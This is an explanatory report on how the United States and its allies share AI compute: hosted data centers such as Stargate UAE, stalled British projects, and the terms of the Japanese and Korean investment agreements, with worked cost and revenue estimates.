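# Pooled compute and joint frontier AI infrastructure among allied states

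## What compute is and what it means for states to share it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers measure it in chips, hours of chip time or electrical power. Pooled compute is capacity that several states pay for or contribute to, with agreed rights to use it. A frontier model, one at or near the best capability available at the time, needs a great deal of compute, and most of the world's supply is in the United States or belongs to American companies. In response, some governments allied with the United States host American data centers, while others invest in data centers in the United States. European states buy supercomputers together, and some governments are considering a joint laboratory that would train frontier models for its members.

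All of this counts as cooperation, but it leaves the partners in very different positions. A country can host one of the largest AI data centers on its continent and have no right to use it, while another can have a guaranteed share of a machine two countries away. Telling such cases apart requires some knowledge of the machines.

### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The central processing unit (CPU) in an ordinary computer handles varied, complicated tasks quickly, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as an add-on card for video games, does simpler arithmetic but performs many operations in parallel. According to *What are AI chips, and what's so special about Nvidia's?* (Young, 2026), training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying enormous grids of numbers, and the best GPUs perform more than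 a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) arithmetic operations every second. One chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven running continuously. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 model that researchers now use as a yardstick, cost $34,000 at release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and, after each batch, slightly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its output. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chip. The weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy compared with the cost of training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A right to the weights therefore differs greatly in value from a right to chip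 time.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model from the American developer xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations to train. One H100 chip working at a quadrillion operations a second would need some 16,000 years to do that. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which would take two months if every chip ran at full speed the whole time. That is roughly 140 million GPU-hours (one chip for one hour), the unit computing centers use to share out machine time. In practice chips never run at full speed the whole time, so the real figures are higher. The compute that goes into frontier models grows about fivefold a year.

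A state cannot simply collect those hours from many small machines. During training, each chip works on a slice of the data or of the model, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results before the next step can begin. A slow link anywhere leaves expensive hardware idle, so builders pack the chips tightly. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses, and needs liquid cooling to remove the heat. A cluster is many such racks connected by one fast network so that they can work on a single job.

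Pooling compute can therefore mean sharing time on separate machines or combining chips into one machine. Ten states that each own 10,000 chips can quite easily swap hours on them, but they will still have no machine with 100,000 chips. Developers can spread one training run over several sites to use spare electricity in different places, but each extra link between sites adds a possible point of failure. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that training at a single site would remain the norm for another two years, though it considered this far from certain.

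Location matters much less for inference. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about 50, while a model needs on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words. A ministry in Tokyo would hardly notice the delay if its answers came from Texas, so its reasons for wanting the machines in Japan would have to be legal, political or economic.

Single sites have meanwhile become very large. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion, and the system needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will need about a gigawatt, as much as the city of Seattle uses. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and SpaceX's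 Colossus 2 in Tennessee now holds it.

The amount of electricity AI data centers need is the plainest reason for allies to consider sharing compute. Epoch AI expects data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts for AI by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generation, but about a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Any of these three countries could power a few gigawatt-scale sites, but would need a great deal of new generation to power as many as the United States.

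### Where the compute stands and who owns it

About 75 percent of the world's AI compute was in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 percent was in the European Union (EU), according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large clusters put China's share at 15 percent and found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had marginal roles. The Chinese figure is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's machines is public.

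Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026, using newer figures from customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 was higher, at 78 percent, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The news report gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models, so counting chips alone would nearly double China's share.

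The allies have little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The gap looks unlikely to close by itself, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* still puts Europe's share at around 5 percent in 2031.

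Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are known as hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI converts every chip into H100s by its peak speed, which only roughly reflects how useful the chip is in practice.

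China's share is 5 percent in the ownership figures but 10 percent in the customs data, partly because the ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls (laws requiring government permission to send goods or technology abroad). Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the roughly one million that Chinese companies are recorded as owning would raise their share to 8 or 9 percent. The ownership and customs figures also cover different periods.

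The 72 percent on American soil and the 71 percent owned by five American firms are overlapping but different sets of chips. A Microsoft data center in Norway would count toward Norway's share by location and Microsoft's share by ownership. A SpaceX cluster in Tennessee counts as American by location but falls outside the five firms' 71 percent. The distinction matters to allies because, if American firms built many more data centers in allied countries, the allies' share by location would rise without changing their share by ownership.

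*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found the same split across the wider AI industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine recorded positions in the supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through companies headquartered there and four through activity on its territory. The report concludes that neither kind of connection alone establishes government control.

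A third list covers the users of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* counts all the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI concluded from such estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories. A state with a large stock of chips may therefore have no frontier developer.

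### Four arrangements and five questions

Allied states can share compute in four main ways. In the most familiar, a US firm builds a data center in an allied country. The firm provides the money, chips and staff, and the host provides land, a grid connection and permits. This is hosted compute, meaning capacity in one state that a foreign company owns or operates. The computing time goes to the firm's customers, wherever they are, and the host gets a reserved share only if it negotiated one.

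An allied government, fund or company can also pay for AI infrastructure in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States near the top as a place to build, using a model in which a data center's returns depend mainly on how fast it is built, so the investment may well be sound. But the investor acquires a claim on profits, and gets time on the chips only if the contract provides for it.

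States pool compute in the strict sense when they buy machines together and divide the computing time. A public computing center usually runs the machine, research groups and companies apply for time, and whoever trains a model generally keeps the weights. Dividing time fairly among members tends to produce many small allocations, but a frontier training run needs all of a very large machine for months.

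A joint laboratory would resolve that tension by giving the cluster to one organization, which trains its own models. Member states would then share the models instead of computing hours, and the founding agreement would have to specify who holds a copy of the weights and on what terms. The table describes each arrangement separately, but actual deals combine them.

| Arrangement | Money | Land and power | Chips and operators | Hours | Weights |
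|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firm builds in an allied country | The firm and its backers, at times with the host | Host state | The firm | The firm and its customers; the host by contract | The developer that trains the model, often American |
| Allied money builds in the United States | Allied governments, funds or companies | United States | Usually a US firm | The operator's customers; the investor by contract | The developer that trains the model, usually American |
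| States buy machines together | Member states and any common budget | One or more members | States buy the chips; a public center operates | Users in the member states, by agreed shares | The user who trains the model |
| States found one laboratory | Founding states, perhaps with private investors | One or more founders, or a rented site | The laboratory, or a cloud company under contract | The laboratory | The laboratory, on terms the founders set |

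In *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, written for the World Economic Forum, Li and Mueller instead classify sharing arrangements by the legal basis of access. They list pooled regional capacity, capacity from a trusted partner, and the digital embassy, in which a state keeps data, and increasingly runs computing work, in another country under agreed legal protections, as Estonia does in Luxembourg. They also warn that shared infrastructure is not automatically cheaper or safer and can lock its users in.

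A deal to share compute can be described by who pays, who hosts, who uses the machines, who owns the results, and who can stop it. These are often different parties. Paying buys a say only where the agreement provides for one, and some contributions, such as cheap land or an early place in the queue for a grid connection, never appear as payments. A host state has jurisdiction over the building and physical access to it, which is much less than being able to use the machines inside. The value of a right to use the machines depends on priority, because a promise of hours means little if paying customers come first when the machines are full. As for results, a government that reaches a model through a company's online service gets answers but no weights, and it loses access when the service ends.

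Several parties usually have the power to stop an arrangement. Li and Mueller ask which rules apply when two countries' laws conflict or a government invokes emergency powers, and whether the user has a workable exit. All four arrangements also depend on the same few companies for chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's designs made up over 66 percent of AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. The United States controls exports of the most advanced ones. Its allies also have leverage earlier in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two of the three main makers of the memory in AI chips, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

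These forms of control take effect at different speeds. A data center operator can cut off a customer the same day. Refusing an export license doesn't affect the chips an ally already has in its data centers, so the ally loses capability only as those chips become outdated. For leading chips since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

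## US companies' data centers in allied and partner countries

A US company's data center in an allied country depends on half a dozen agreements, and trouble with any one of them can delay the rest. A landowner has to provide the site, and a grid operator has to supply enough electricity. A developer, often local, puts up the buildings. Someone buys the chips and, for some destinations, gets a US export license. An operator, usually American, installs the machines and runs them. An anchor customer commits in advance to most of the computing time, which gives lenders a reason to finance the site. The host government may also negotiate some capacity for itself.

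The most ambitious project of this kind is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a close US defense partner but not a treaty ally.

### Stargate UAE, from land to chips

Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that builds AI infrastructure, mostly in the United States. Its first cluster abroad is under construction in Abu Dhabi. News reports mix up three figures for the project: the UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centers, Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that, and the opening phase of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity.

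The US and UAE presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025 under an agreement between their governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The site covers 10 square miles and will run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

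Stargate UAE is being built by G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is the developer, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems and Cisco will provide network security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. The host country's national champion therefore seems to be paying for OpenAI's hardware, whereas in the usual hosting deal the American company pays for its own machines.

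The chips were the hardest part to arrange. Most countries can import advanced AI chips without a US license, subject to checks on who will use them, but Washington had restricted sales to the UAE because of its close ties to China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to the chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

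The first licenses under the agreement covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips (Middle East AI News, *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*). In November 2025 Washington also let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Stargate UAE's first phase will probably hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips (The New Arab, *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*), so G42's approval covered roughly a third of them. A year after the groundbreaking, the UAE's embassy in Washington announced that a first batch of chips had arrived (Wccftech, *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*).

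In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case licensing of AI chip shipments to the UAE with a list of approved names. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a shipment needs no license if every final recipient and user is on the list. The list has the UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else still needs a license or must apply to join. The builder, both operators and the expected user of Stargate UAE are all on the list, so they can receive chips without a license.

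The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless both have become US companies by then, which is an unusual condition to put on a host country's national champion. If G42 met it, a US company would probably own the chips in Abu Dhabi, even if its shareholders were still Emirati. The chips would count toward the UAE's share of the world's compute by location and toward the US share by ownership.

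The Commerce Department's 2025 announcement reserves the campus's computing resources for US hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers". According to press accounts of the negotiations that month, G42 would get about a fifth of 500,000 chips a year and American companies would get the rest. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models, but this describes the cluster's size and doesn't entitle those agencies to any of its chips.

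Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put the site's operating capacity at zero megawatts on November 18, 2026, and expected 200 megawatts in December. Land clearing began in June 2025, and satellite images from November 2025 showed two partly finished buildings. On December 8, 2026, Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that both were complete. Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) described the same announcement, from Khazna, as the end of a major construction stage. Finished buildings provide no compute until the chips are installed and the power is on, but the project is close to schedule by industry standards.

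Epoch AI estimates that the first phase will cost $7.6 billion and have the computing power of 253,000 H100 chips. Its median date for reaching the full gigawatt is January 2028, and it estimates the total cost at $37.9 billion, compared with $30 billion in the Reuters report. The 2028 date is a rough guess because Epoch AI extrapolated it from the pace of the first two buildings and its most recent high-resolution image is a year old.

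### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

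Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that Emirati officials were redrawing the plan. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, would go ahead with extra protection against air attack. The rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across several sites around the country instead of one campus, with some of it underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or timing, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

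Training works best on one tightly connected site, so the dispersed part of the campus would probably be less useful for training frontier models, even if its total megawatts stayed the same.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their model of a 100-megawatt data center to estimate how the war would affect returns. Before the war, the UAE ranked first of ten countries. In a short-war scenario, with a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and annual insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending, its returns fall 1.7 percent below those in the United States. In a longer war, with a year's delay and insurance at 1 percent, they fall 7.8 percent below, and the UAE drops to sixth. The researchers call these estimates highly uncertain. Insurance at those rates would cost $38 million to $76 million a year for the opening phase of Stargate UAE, based on Epoch AI's figure for its capital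 spending. A project of that size could afford this, and the delay would reduce returns more than the insurance would.

The war also made the chips easier to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July rule. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran. The war therefore strengthened the UAE's case for installing American hardware at the site within a few months of exposing the site to missiles.

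### How Washington backs the projects

The UAE agreement is the most detailed of several technology agreements between Washington and other governments. These agreements mainly settle the political conditions under which companies will invest, and they seldom commit public money. The conditions include what the partner will do about China, how it will keep chips from being diverted and what it will invest in return. The UAE's commitments include matching investment in AI infrastructure in the United States.

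President Trump created the broader American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, the government asks groups of companies to propose complete export packages, from chips and data centers to models, security and applications. The companies must specify who will build, own and operate the data centers. Selected packages can receive loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance from federal lenders. That insurance could matter in the Gulf, because many ordinary commercial policies do not cover war damage.

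At an AI summit in India in early 2026, the administration added a "national champions" initiative, new financing and a technology corps, according to *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026). The initiative would fit partner countries' leading AI companies into the American package. The financing would come through the World Bank, the Export-Import Bank (which lends to foreign buyers of American goods) and the US government's development finance agency. The technology corps, part of the Peace Corps, would help public services abroad use AI.

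Partner countries know that the program is meant to sell American systems. Scott and Pan, who want the United States to lead in AI, report that allies "remain skeptical of US intent" and worry that Washington could shut their systems down in a dispute. Some governments are considering favoring local suppliers in public contracts, though in early 2026 Scott and Pan still thought this was more of a risk than something already happening. They recommend selling allied components alongside American ones. The national champions initiative partly does this, but a local company that joins an American package still depends on American chips and usually on American models.

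### What the pledges have delivered

The United Kingdom received the largest set of announcements. On September 18, 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It is not legally binding and does not require any company to build a data center. American technology firms timed their investment announcements for the visit, and the British government put the total at £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The United States suspended work on the memorandum that December in a dispute over wider trade terms.

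OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced Stargate UK in the same week. OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and that this could grow to 31,000. In April 2026 it paused the project, citing energy costs and the regulatory environment.

Microsoft's plans for Loughton, in Essex, went wrong because the site could not get grid power in time. Nscale was to build a £2 billion data center there, and Microsoft would use it for what the companies called the country's largest AI supercomputer. It was to have 23,040 GB300 chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026), under a quarter of the number that the opening phase in Abu Dhabi will probably hold. In March 2026 the land was still in use as a scaffolding yard. In October, Cawley reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of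 delay* (2026) that the grid could not supply the site for years. The data center needs 90 megawatts and was due to open in 2027, but the local network operator told Nscale to expect power in the early 2030s, according to InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026).

Two weeks later Microsoft left. It was the only customer that Nscale had publicly announced for the site (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*), but the site now has neither a power supply nor a known tenant. Power is a wider problem in Britain, where the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted 315 data centers waiting for grid connections in June 2026, with a combined request of 73 gigawatts.

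The table lists these two projects alongside some of the larger pledges to other countries, with the sums and sizes the companies announced.

| Host | Pledge | Date | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Microsoft: $30 billion (£22 billion) for 2025–2028, including the Loughton supercomputer | September 2025 | Nothing running at Loughton; Microsoft left the site in October 2026 |
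| United Kingdom | OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale: Stargate UK, up to 8,000 chips, possibly 31,000 later | September 2025 | Paused in April 2026 |
| Norway | Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker: Stargate Norway, about $1 billion for the first 20 megawatts of a planned 230, with OpenAI as first customer | July 2025 | Microsoft reportedly took over capacity meant for OpenAI in April 2026 |
| Japan | Amazon: 2.26 trillion yen (about $15 billion) by 2027 | January 2024 | Spending period still open; no target in megawatts or chips |
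| Australia | Amazon: A$20 billion for 2025–2029 | June 2025 | Spending period still open; no major AI cluster publicly known to be running in the country in mid-2026 |
| Australia | OpenAI and the local developer NextDC: A$7 billion campus in Sydney | December 2025 | Began as a memorandum of understanding, not a firm order |
| South Korea | Amazon and SK Group: 7 trillion won (about $5 billion) for 100 megawatts at Ulsan | June 2025 | First 41 megawatts not due until late 2027 |
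| India | Google: $15 billion for 2026–2030, for a site at Visakhapatnam | October 2025 | First year of five |

Both British projects had early delivery dates and well-known customers, but neither has produced a working cluster. The Norwegian site still has the same purpose, but its main customer has changed. Microsoft had already signed a five-year, $6.2 billion contract for capacity there in September 2025, and such a contract is much better evidence that a data center will open than a plan to be the first customer.

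It is too early to judge most of the other pledges. They run to 2027 or later, and few specify a verifiable amount of computing power. A company can spend A$20 billion in Australia as promised without building a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, because the money also pays for ordinary cloud services. Experience in India suggests these projects may take years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Colt began operating a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land, while OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its Texas site in thirteen months.

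### Taking apart a $30 billion pledge

Microsoft has pledged to spend $30 billion in Britain over four years, but only about half of that, some $15 billion, is capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure, or about $3.75 billion a year. The rest pays for Microsoft's operations in the country, including the cost of a large business that already existed.

Some of the spending Microsoft pledged in September 2025 may not be new. The pledge covers a period that starts in 2025, and it overlaps in time with the company's November 2023 promise to spend £2.5 billion on British AI infrastructure over three years. Outsiders can't tell how much of the later sum Microsoft would have spent anyway.

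Epoch AI's cost estimate for the opening phase in Abu Dhabi works out to $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that price, the $15 billion in capital spending would pay for just under 400 megawatts over four years if all of it went into AI data centers. That would add substantially to British capacity, but it would be less than half of one gigawatt-scale site in Texas.

Most of the money would then leave Britain. IT equipment, mainly chips and servers, accounts for the large majority of the cost of building an AI data center, and Britain makes very little of it. If equipment took two-thirds of the $15 billion capital budget, $10 billion would go to Nvidia and other suppliers, mostly American firms and their Asian manufacturers. That would leave $5 billion for land, buildings and electrical work, a sixth of the headline figure. The equipment share could be higher or lower, but at any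 plausible share, local spending would be far below $30 billion.

The Loughton site also creates a risk of double counting. Nscale was to spend £2 billion on the site, and Microsoft was to pay Nscale for using it. A government that adds the two sums together counts the same machines twice. The chip figures for Stargate UK have a different weakness, because they were tentative. OpenAI would only explore an initial 8,000 chips, and the 31,000 figure was an option to expand beyond that.

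### What the host gains and what stays with the operator

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with current Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year at that rate. In their baseline, electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue, or under $120 million a year. This is the largest regular payment certain to go to the host's own economy, since power has to come from nearby. Replacing equipment as it wears out and becomes outdated costs about seven times as much as electricity, according to an investment firm they cite, and that money goes to the chip suppliers.

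The host can tax the site and the profits that the operator books in the country, but many hosts waive some of this tax to attract the project. In the same model, typical tax breaks from American states are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt data center over its life, while opening a year sooner is worth about $550 million. A government that can shorten the wait for permits and power can therefore offer something worth more than a tax break, at less cost to the treasury. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to bargain with that speed, for example by offering faster approval to projects that bring clean energy, pay for grid improvements or make tax commitments. A government could also ask for computing time in return for faster approval. Britain had little to bargain with at Loughton, because nobody could supply the power.

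Most of the promised jobs are outside the data center. Amazon estimated that its pledged spending in Japan would support an average of 30,500 full-time jobs a year in local businesses. Such estimates include jobs at builders, suppliers and other firms in the supply chain, and much of that work ends when construction does. A running data center needs few technicians and guards relative to its cost.

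Reserved computing time would be worth more to a host that wants its own AI industry. Few announcements include it. Most promise the country "capacity" without saying who may use it or with what priority. The UAE did better than most, since its government and two of its companies can import chips for their own use. But it also offered more than most allies could, including money for the hardware, vast amounts of power and investment in the United States.

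A host country gains some legal power over the operator. It can set planning conditions, enforce its data protection law on the site and send inspectors into the building. For a hospital or ministry that cannot send its records abroad, a data center within the country may be the only way to use an advanced model. The operator still decides which customers to take, what to charge them, which models to run and whether to stay.

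## Allied money for AI infrastructure on US soil

Allied governments and companies also put money into AI infrastructure in the United States. The largest commitments come from trade deals. In 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on most trading partners, then lowered them for governments that promised to invest in America. Japan promised $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion. Each got a general tariff of 15 percent instead of the 25 percent it had faced.

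The money is for several industries. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Japanese deal says the investments will go to projects "selected by President Trump". In October 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more than half of Japan's money might go to electricity and energy, according to S&P Global. Data centers are the main reason the US needs so much more power. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's deal includes a commitment to buy American AI chips, which would at least put the machines in Europe.

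### How the Japanese mechanism works

Japan and the United States set out the terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* signed on September 4, 2025. An investment committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president chooses among them. Before making a recommendation, the investment committee should consult a second committee about strategic and legal concerns. The second committee has members from both countries but no veto.

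After the president chooses a project, Washington notifies Japan, which pays its share in dollars into an account chosen by the Commerce Department. The memorandum sets the payment date at "no less than" 45 business days after the notice. Read literally, that is a minimum wait, but *No '45-Day Safety Net' for U.S. Investments* (Kim, 2026) says officials on both sides have reportedly treated it as a deadline.

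The money goes into a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold one investment. The United States manages and controls the company as its general partner. It also intends to help the project get federal land, water, power, faster permits and customers, and should choose Japanese suppliers over other foreign ones where it can.

The cash the project earns is split in two stages. The governments first take half each until each has received the memorandum's "deemed allocation". This is what Japan would be owed if it had made a loan: interest on the unpaid balance, part of the principal and any arrears. The principal is spread over 20 years or the life of the project, whichever is shorter, and the interest rate is a benchmark for six-month dollar borrowing plus an agreed margin. The United States then receives 90 percent of anything left over, and Japan receives 10 percent. Chou, of the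 Hudson Institute, points out that the July 2025 outline of the deal mentioned only a 90–10 split, without explaining how it would work, so the first stage is an improvement for Japan.

After consulting the United States, Japan may refuse to fund a project. If it does, its priority share shrinks to the principal, without interest, until the United States has gained an amount equal to the money Japan withheld. The US president may also raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chooses.

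The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it by written notice. The United States relies on tariffs to enforce it. CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal* notes that the executive order lowering Japan's tariffs allows for changes if Japan fails to meet its commitments, and requires the commerce secretary to monitor Japan's progress.

### A $10 billion project in numbers

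Suppose Japan provides all $10 billion for a power plant at 5 percent interest, and the plant lasts at least 20 years. The plant earns $2 billion a year after costs and taxes. In the first year, Japan is due $500 million in interest and $500 million in principal. The United States gets an equal $1 billion, which uses up the rest. As Japan's balance falls, the interest falls too, and more of the cash moves into the 90–10 stage.

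| Year | Due to Japan | Japan receives | United States receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 10 | $775 million | $820 million | $1,180 million |
| 20 | $525 million | $620 million | $1,380 million |
| Total over 20 years | $15.25 billion | $16.2 billion | $23.8 billion |

Japan gets back its $10 billion, plus $5.25 billion in interest and just under $1 billion more. The United States receives $23.8 billion without investing any cash. If the plant keeps running after Japan has been repaid, the United States gets $1.8 billion a year and Japan gets $200 million. This calculation applies the formula year by year, as its definitions read. Officials often describe the deal more simply, as an equal split until the investor has been repaid and a 90–10 split afterward.

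Because half of the cash goes to the United States from the start, a project has to earn twice what a lender would normally need. Here that is $2 billion in the first year, or 20 percent of the cost. A project that earns less can still be a good investment for the American side but a poor one for Japan. If the plant earned only $1.2 billion a year, each country would receive $12 billion over 20 years, and Japan would still be owed about $6.7 billion.

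If Washington penalized Japan for declining to fund another project by cutting its priority share of this plant, Japan's first-year income from the plant would fall from $1 billion to $600 million.

### How the Korean terms differ

South Korea and the United States signed their own memorandum, *대한민국 정부와 미합중국 정부 간의 전략적 투자에 관한 양해각서* (2025), on November 14, 2025. The US president again chooses the projects, the cash is split in the same two stages, and refusing to pay brings the same penalties. The biggest difference is that South Korea never has to pay more than $20 billion in a year. According to Financial News (2025), South Korea's industry minister called this cap a deal-breaker in the negotiations and said that Japan's deal has nothing like it.

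The cap of $20 billion a year protects the won. The full $350 billion equals about four-fifths of South Korea's foreign exchange reserves, and converting that much won into dollars could push the currency down sharply. Under the cap, South Korea will need at least ten years to pay the $200 billion it must invest itself, although Washington must choose the projects by January 19, 2029. Japan is supposed to make its investments by that date, which would require an average of more than $160 billion a year.

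The other $150 billion is for shipbuilding and can include direct investment by Korean companies as well as loans and guarantees. The Korean government will not have to share profits from this part with Washington, according to Asia Economy's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025). None of the shipbuilding money is for AI, so the relevant Korean figure is at most $200 billion.

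South Korea also obtained some financial safeguards. It pays in installments as a project reaches set milestones, and it can recommend a project manager. The US committee should propose only "commercially reasonable" projects, meaning those it believes in good faith will earn enough to cover the interest and any arrears. If it becomes clear South Korea won't be repaid within 20 years, the two governments will discuss a fairer split. South Korea has since set a stricter test of its own. *$200B Korea-US strategic investment to require full principal and interest recovery* (Yang, 2026) reports that the country will go ahead only with projects forecast to repay all principal and interest.

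The Korean projects have already lost one safeguard. They were all to sit under a single umbrella company, so that profits from one could cover losses on another. Kim reports that Washington insisted on separate accounts for each project in the formal contract. The umbrella company remains, but it can no longer offset losses in this way.

### What the money is building

Most of the AI-related projects approved so far are power plants. The table gives the announced sums, some of which are upper limits.

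| Investor | Project | Sum | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.2 gigawatts of gas power at Portsmouth, Ohio, for a planned 10-gigawatt data center campus | $33.3 billion | Groundbreaking due in late 2026, first power by 2028 |
| Japan | Up to 10 gigawatts of gas power, built by the American utility NextEra | About $33 billion | Final agreements signed and a funding milestone reached in August |
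| Japan | First of two GlobalFoundries chip plants in New York | About $10 billion of up to $21 billion | Chosen in October; construction due to start in 2026 |
| South Korea | 6.5 gigawatts of gas power at Encinal, Texas, for data centers next to the plant | $22.3 billion | $2.4 billion paid; construction due to start in 2027 |
| South Korea | Eight nuclear reactors | Up to $120 billion | Framework only, with no final sites |
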